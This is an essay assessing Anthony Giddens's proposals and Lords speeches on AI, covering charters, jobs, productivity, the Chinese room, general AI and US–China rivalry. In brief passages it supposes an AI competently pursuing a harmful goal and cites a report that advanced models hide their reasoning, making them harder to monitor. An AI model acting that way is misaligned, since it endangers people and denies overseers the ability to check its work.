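Giddens says the charter would guide practical action by governments and public agencies, so they would presumably enforce it. He doesn't say which ones, although most of the companies he had in mind are American and a British regulator has limited power over them. He also doesn't say who must obey the charter, and he mentions no penalty. He describes its elements as things "AI" should do, which could mean duties for the company that builds a system, the bank that uses it or the ministry that buys it.

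The committee was only a little clearer about enforcement. It did not want its code to have legal force at first. Companies would sign up to it, and a body such as the government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could oversee them. In extreme cases the body could withdraw its "seal of approval", but a company that could do without the seal would lose nothing.

The committee knew that voluntary principles were weak. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company ensured that staff followed its own principles, he struggled to answer, saying this was not his "core thinking" as a technologist. Lynch thought voluntary measures could not work because nobody had agreed what was acceptable. The centre never ran the scheme, and in 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

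The main objection to Giddens's charter is that a ruler who can break a promise without penalty will probably do so when it becomes inconvenient. Nemitz (2018), who worked on justice policy at the European Commission, raised a similar difficulty in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*. Chadwick (2018) reports that Nemitz asked which problems of AI could safely be left to ethics and which needed law. He worried about companies that simultaneously had money to buy influence, controlled the places where public debate happens, collected personal data and dominated investment in AI. Such companies can also help write the ethical principles they later promise to follow.

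A charter can shape later law even if nobody can enforce it at first. In openDemocracy's *Digital rights and freedoms*, the political theorist Guy Aitchison describes Magna Carta as a "work in progress". By 1354, Parliament had widened its protection from free men to men of any "estate or condition". Its symbolism later inspired the Levellers, who demanded democratic rights during the English civil war, and then the campaigns against slavery. The committee hoped for something similar, and said its code could in time become the basis for statutory regulation.

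This reply is right about Magna Carta, but the charter took centuries to develop and depended on kings who wanted taxes. For Giddens's charter to develop in the same way, governments would have to control something that technology companies want, and they do control permission to sell to their citizens. A government with a large market can make its principles a condition of entry, but a company may leave a small country rather than accept them.

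The writer Cory Doctorow objected to the whole approach, though he did not mention Giddens. In *Big Tech*, Doctorow (2018) complained that critics of the companies wanted a constitutional monarchy, in which officials place modest limits on Google and Facebook but accept their right to rule. He argued that expensive rules can protect these companies, because they can afford to comply and their future competitors cannot. He preferred to make the companies smaller by forcing them to sell businesses, limiting their acquisitions and letting rivals connect to their services without permission.

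Some evidence supports Doctorow's worry about rules. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that in the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of services such as advertising, and the market for those services became 17% more concentrated. Giddens partly agreed with Doctorow, since he wanted to break up data monopolies and give people more control of their data, but he put neither aim in the charter.

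### Other charters, and laws with penalties

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called for an online Magna Carta four years before Giddens did. Transcend Media Service's *An Online Magna Carta* (2014) reprints the Guardian's interview with him from the web's twenty-fifth anniversary, soon after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British spy agencies. Berners-Lee therefore wanted to protect privacy, free speech and responsible anonymity from governments as well as companies. His proposal is closer to the original Magna Carta than Giddens's, which treats the state mainly as the remedy. Berners-Lee hoped that people in each country would draft a digital bill of rights.

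The table compares both proposals with four later documents. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU.

| Document | Author | Who must act | Main rights or duties | Enforcement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berners-Lee's call, 2014 | Berners-Lee, with public campaigns | Governments and companies | Privacy, free speech, an open web | None | No global charter adopted |
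| Giddens's charter, 2018 | Giddens, adapting the Lords code | Unclear, probably governments | Five elements for AI | None stated | Never adopted |
| Contract for the Web, 2019 | Berners-Lee's Web Foundation and partners | Governments, companies and citizens | Access, privacy, civil debate | Removal from the list of supporters | Its foundation has closed |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | OECD governments | Governments and organisations using AI | Fairness, transparency, safety, accountability | None; not legally binding | Current, revised in 2024 |
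| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU legislators | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Bans on some uses, duties for others | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Partly in effect |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Council of Europe members and other countries | Governments that ratify it | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Reports to other members | Not in force at the start of the year |

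The Contract for the Web was Berners-Lee's attempt to turn his call into a document. It has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens, so it is much clearer than Giddens about who must do what. Google and Facebook supported it without having to change their business models, and the worst penalty was removal from the list of supporters. The Web Foundation, which ran the contract, closed in 2024.

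The OECD principles are also voluntary, but they are the best modern evidence that such principles can grow into law. The EU and the Council of Europe both based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's. The principles' influence probably comes more from the 42 governments that backed them at their launch in 2019 than from any advantage over Giddens's list.

The EU AI Act sets out details that Giddens left open, namely which companies have which duties, which authorities enforce them and what fines apply. It bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that cause significant harm, which covers part of Giddens's fifth element. It also provides for intelligibility, as the committee understood it, by giving people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them, such as the rejection of a job application.

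However, an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also exempts military AI, so it does not restrict machines with autonomous power to destroy.

Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, comes closer to a charter limiting the power of large technology companies. It applies to a handful of companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and its main obligations took effect in March 2024. It restricts how gatekeepers combine personal data from different services and, as Doctorow wanted, makes them open parts of their systems to competitors. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the law. Both companies appealed but changed some of their practices.

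The Council of Europe convention comes closest to the international agreement that Giddens wanted. A witness had told the Lords committee about the organisation's early plans for a common legal framework. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Countries do not have to apply it to national defence, and each government can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means.

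## Speeches on work, machine intelligence and the US–China race

Giddens began questioning committee witnesses about digital technology in 2014, and spoke about it in the Lords from 2015 to 2023. As of February 2026, his latest speech in Parallel Parliament's index was on advanced AI, in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. He apparently did not speak when the Lords debated the risk of human extinction from superintelligence in January 2026.

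### Jobs

In April 2016 peers debated a report by the accountancy firm Deloitte that found technology had created more jobs than it destroyed over 144 years. Lord Borwick, who opened the debate, said that the number of accountants in England and Wales had risen from about 10,000 in 1871 to 216,000, despite calculators and computers (House of Lords, 2016). Giddens called the report a useful counterblast to simple talk of robots taking jobs, but he would not project its finding into the future. He said the digital revolution was moving far faster than the industrial one and had put everyone in "a kind of 'don't know' world".

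Giddens also questioned Deloitte's account of where new jobs would come from. Its economists argued that machines lower costs, leaving people with money to spend on other things, which creates work. Giddens doubted that consumption could keep growing in a world short of resources. This objection is weaker, because people can spend the money on services that use few resources. In the same debate, the astronomer Lord Rees noted that the fastest-growing jobs since the 1990s included nursing auxiliaries, teaching assistants and care workers.

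By October 2017 Giddens was gloomier. In *Future of Work*, Giddens (2017) told peers that services could repeat the steep fall in manufacturing's share of jobs, a fall he also raised with ministers that December. He cited the economist Jeffrey Sachs's figure that Americans aged 15 and over average only 3 hours 11 minutes of paid work a day, and called this "the retreat of work from life". The arithmetic is correct, since 42.1% of them work on an average day, for 7 hours 34 minutes each. But the average includes weekends, pensioners and teenagers at school, so it can fall because people live or study longer, even if automation eliminates no jobs.

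He also said automation had caused 85% of the job losses in American manufacturing, a claim economists dispute. Susan Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, argued that such estimates rely on statistics for the computer industry and understate the effect of trade.

His most alarming number came from Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, who calculated that automation threatened 15 million British jobs, about half the total. Haldane adapted a method that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had devised at Oxford. They asked experts whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to hundreds more. The method estimates what machines could technically do over several decades, but not how many employers will find them worth buying or how many new jobs will appear. Britain had about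 32 million people in work when Giddens spoke and about 34 million in 2025.

But Giddens did not predict mass unemployment. He said nobody knew whether new jobs would replace the old ones, and he rejected "the old chestnut" that new jobs must appear because they always had. He is right that the past record proves little if the new machines differ in the relevant way, and earlier machines could not write a legal letter. But he admitted that his own figures show a country can lose most of its factory jobs and still have high employment. He wanted the state to track trends and to attach benefits to workers instead of jobs, which would help whichever forecast is right.

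The early evidence on how generative AI affects work is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. There was no such fall for older workers in the same occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours.

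Those studies mostly cover weaker systems than the ones now on sale. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a professional's work on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Employers have had little time to react to a change of that size, so Giddens's "don't know" still seems the best answer on jobs.

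### Productivity

Ten days after the Lords committee published its report, a minister told peers that AI could greatly raise productivity. Giddens replied on 26 April 2018 that he was "deeply sceptical", because the digital revolution had so far come with declining productivity. More precisely, productivity growth had declined. British output per hour grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and much more slowly in the decade after it.

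One explanation for weak productivity is that national accounts leave out free services such as Google's search engine, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already told Giddens's earlier committee in the House of Lords' *Digital Skills* (2014) evidence. Another is that new technology takes time to raise productivity. Giddens compared digital technology to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild them around the new machines. Weak productivity in 2018 was therefore poor evidence about what AI would eventually do.

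His scepticism has held up reasonably well so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of American productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

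### Machines that extend people

Giddens's remedy was intelligence augmentation, which means designing machines to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. In the *Digital Understanding* debate of September 2017, he urged the government to favour it and asked for human contact where callers now met automated voices. In *Queen's Speech*, Giddens (2015) had given an example of technology bringing people together, saying that remote monitoring and video calls had let 90% of Danes die at home in the company of loved ones. That cannot be true of the whole country, since most Danes still die in hospitals and nursing homes, though some local project may have achieved it.

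The same machine can augment one worker and replace another. In the April 2018 exchange the minister, Lord Ashton, cited the airline KLM, which had doubled the number of text enquiries it handled in a year with only 6% more agents. Each agent therefore dealt with about 89% more enquiries. Because enquiries doubled, nobody had to lose a job. If they had stayed level, KLM would have needed little more than half its original agents. The software would have been the same in both cases, so its designer can't guarantee that it will augment workers rather than replace them. That also depends on demand and on the employer.

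In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2026) distinguishes harmful displacement of human mental work from beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement. One of her examples of replacement is the alarm clock, which took over from the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers by tapping on their windows. Giddens's choice between replacing and extending people leaves out replacement that does little harm.

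### The Chinese room

A week after questioning Bostrom and two computer scientists about general AI, Giddens set out his view of machine intelligence to Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2017), dated 17 October, he complained that people used the word "intelligence" in an amazingly vague way. To be human, he said, you have to know what things mean, and you can't know that unless you act in the world and belong to a society and a culture. As far as he could see, that would never apply to machines, and he then cited the philosopher John Searle.

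Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, while people pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in an English rulebook, copies out the shapes it gives as a reply, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Suppose a slip asks whether it is raining, and he returns one that says yes, take an umbrella. He doesn't know that either slip was about the weather. Searle says a computer also handles symbols by their shape, so running a program can never by itself produce understanding.

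The main objection, the systems reply, is that the man does not understand Chinese but is only one part of a system, and the understanding may belong to the whole, including the rulebook and his notes. No single nerve cell understands English either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. His critics respond that the man would then be running a second system, whose understanding he need not share. The man's ignorance therefore does not prove that the room lacks understanding, though the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands.

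Giddens's argument differs from Searle's. He thinks meaning comes from acting in the world among other people, which fits his older view that language exists only because people keep speaking it. Searle considered a program that controls a robot with cameras and limbs, and denied that the body would help the program understand, because the cameras would only supply more symbols. On Giddens's reasoning, the body might help a good deal. A robot that worked in a kitchen and picked up the habits of the people there would meet at least some of his conditions, so he needs a further argument to say that no machine could ever meet them all.

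The committee did not have time to discuss any of this, and the chairman postponed the subject. Viscount Ridley said that he nearly always agreed with Giddens but was not sure he did here.

### General AI and existential risk

In the November 2018 debate on the committee's report, Giddens agreed that progress in deep learning was not progress towards general AI, which he described as AI that "mimics or surpasses human intelligence". He added that there were "good logical reasons" why this would never happen. He did not give them, but presumably meant the ones he had given Winfield.

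They don't support that conclusion. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. His argument is about what happens inside the room, and it sets no limit on what a machine can do. A system that matches human performance at most tasks counts as general AI in the sense used in the 2018 debate, whether or not it understands anything.

AI has become much more capable since then. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The same kind of system can also write software and answer medical questions. Yet the research group Epoch AI found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), that none of six recent models met the standard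 it expects of employees on any task drawn from its own work. AI still falls short of people in important ways, but Giddens's "never" will probably prove wrong.

Ruling out general AI also conflicts with what Giddens said later. Giddens (2020), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, told peers that AI's trajectory was "essentially unknown and very difficult to calculate", and used this as a reason for governments to plan further ahead. In 2014, when Giddens suggested to Bostrom that machines might be a long way from overtaking people, Bostrom advised him to spread his probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of dismissing the idea.

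In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Giddens (2023) softened his position, allowing that machines might replicate human consciousness and even improve on it "in some sense". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Giddens did "not wholly agree" with him, because he thought science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. He expected people and intelligent machines to merge gradually, and saw little chance of reversing this.

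The point about science is good. Nine outside mathematicians checked the OpenAI proof before others relied on it, so human institutions still mattered after a machine had done the mathematics. But this does not answer Hinton, because an AI system would not have to replace science to be dangerous. A virus can do great damage without institutions or understanding, and so could an AI system that competently pursued a harmful goal, even if Searle were right about it.

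Lord Ravensdale, who opened the same debate in House of Lords (2023), sounded more like the earlier Giddens. He said a machine far beyond human intellect would have no historical parallel, and compared humanity's position with that of the Aztecs in 1519, just before Cortés's ships appeared. He concluded that governments should spend money now to guard against the worst cases. Giddens's theory of manufactured risk supports this conclusion, since in that theory a lack of past disasters is little comfort when the danger is new.

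AI companies themselves now issue such warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should therefore demand more from them than promises of economic growth. (Wachter had given evidence to the Lords committee in 2017.)

### Opaque systems and facial recognition

Giddens made his best point on accountability in the session with Winfield. Winfield thought it should always be possible to find out why an AI system had made a decision, and he opposed using opaque systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis. Giddens pointed out that nobody can make every decision in human medicine transparent either. Medicine relies on supervising bodies, a professional code and the patient's ability to question a decision, and he thought AI needed similar institutions wherever people used it. Winfield agreed, and suggested separate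 watchdogs for care robots and driverless cars.

This is more practical than demanding a full explanation each time, but it works only if the supervisors can investigate. Winfield's model was the flight recorder, which lets investigators reconstruct a crash. Giddens also thought that driverless cars might never become common, because lawyers could not settle who was responsible. Parliament settled that question in 2024, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities.

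Giddens returned to the subject in February 2020. In *Algorithms*, Giddens (2020) described a Chinese disease centre that used AI to cut its genetic analysis of the coronavirus from days to 30 minutes, although nobody knew exactly how the system reached its result. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. He said it had beaten the world champion, but an earlier version did that. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier versions, so the error does not affect his point that accountability now meant much more than correcting a few biased algorithms. AI reasoning has since become harder to follow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

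In the same speech he asked ministers to regulate facial recognition, citing the cameras a developer had installed at King's Cross in London. He also warned against copying the surveillance of authoritarian states. Six months later the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces have since expanded their use of facial recognition, and the Home Office did not begin consulting on a specific legal framework until December 2025.

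He was also interested in a Californian proposal for public data banks, which would combine companies' data with public data and reward companies for sharing it. He mentioned a parallel experiment in Toronto involving Google. Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs abandoned that project three months later, after long arguments over privacy and who would control the data.

### Weapons and cyberattack

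Giddens thought augmentation mattered most in weapons. In 2018 he asked about efforts by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a "glass box" weapon, by which he meant one that keeps human beings in the loop. But a glass box is a system whose workings people can see, which is different from a system that people control. An operator may approve every strike a computer recommends without knowing why it chose the target, and a weapon whose workings are fully understood may still fire without human approval.

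The committee had heard a good case for human control from Konstantinos Karachalios, an engineer who appeared with Winfield. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw computers report an American missile attack, judged the report false, and ignored it. Some drones in the war in Ukraine leave less room for such a judgment. The operator picks a target, and the drone can finish its attack even after jamming cuts the radio link and nobody can call it back.

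In December 2015 Giddens also asked the government about a possible cyberattack on the financial system. He thought the system was weakest in the connections between banks and the rest of the economy. He cited an observer who feared "financial Armageddon" because most money is now electronic. The minister replied by listing the exercises that banks and regulators had held.

### AlphaGo and China

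In his 2018 speech, Giddens argued that DeepMind had changed world politics without Britain noticing. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Giddens said that 280 million Chinese people had watched the five matches and that China fell into an "AI fever". He said people called the event China's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

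Giddens had merged two matches. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that 280 million viewers watched AlphaGo's five games against the Korean player Lee Sedol in March 2016. The match with Ke Jie had three games, and the Chinese authorities stopped broadcasters from showing it live. Giddens probably took his account from Kai-Fu Lee's book, because he uses several of its phrases. The mistake barely affects his argument, since Kai-Fu Lee credits both matches with the Chinese enthusiasm for AI, and the government published its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie lost.

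Giddens made a more important error about money when he said the Chinese government would directly invest $22 billion in AI by 2020, though he noticed that a colleague had quite different figures. The 2017 plan set a target of 150 billion yuan, then about $22 billion, for the size of China's core AI industry. Giddens, or his source, seems to have mistaken the industry's expected size for government spending. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold (2019) estimated that public spending on AI research in 2018 was a few billion dollars.

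The mistake made China's effort look more like a state project than it was. Giddens compared it with the bullet trains, which the Chinese state built. Private investors and companies have done much more of the work in AI. Lee reports that Chinese venture capital made up 48% of the world total for AI in 2017, and the strongest Chinese models now come from companies such as Moonshot. But Giddens was right about the race. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available American models in December 2026, by Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

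Giddens accepted that Britain could not match the investment of the US or China, but thought it could still be a pioneer with active help from the state. Britain has been most successful as a pioneer in testing, through its AI Security Institute. DeepMind still does leading research in London, but Google owns it.

### Rivalry and regulation

By 2023 Giddens saw the race as an obstacle to regulation. He said tensions between Russia, China and the West would probably disrupt global efforts, as they had in earlier eras, and that AI had been linked to war from the start. In his account, the American government created AI through ARPA and DARPA in response to Sputnik 2, "which carried Yuri Gagarin into space".

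Giddens was right that Soviet launches prompted the creation of DARPA, but wrong to put Gagarin aboard Sputnik. DARPA's *History and Timeline* dates the agency, originally called ARPA, to February 1958, after the first two Sputniks. Sputnik 2 carried a dog, Laika, in November 1957, and Gagarin flew in Vostok 1 in April 1961. Giddens's claim that the agency created AI is a more serious mistake. Researchers had named the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, before the agency existed. The agency became a major funder of AI in the 1960s, which supports a link with the Cold War but not a military origin.

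His forecast about regulation was broadly correct. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration just over three months after he spoke, but they have agreed no binding rules on AI. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

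Giddens did not foresee that the US–China rivalry could give a government more power over its own companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The US government had no general licensing law for AI, but it used powers meant for foreign rivals against a domestic company.
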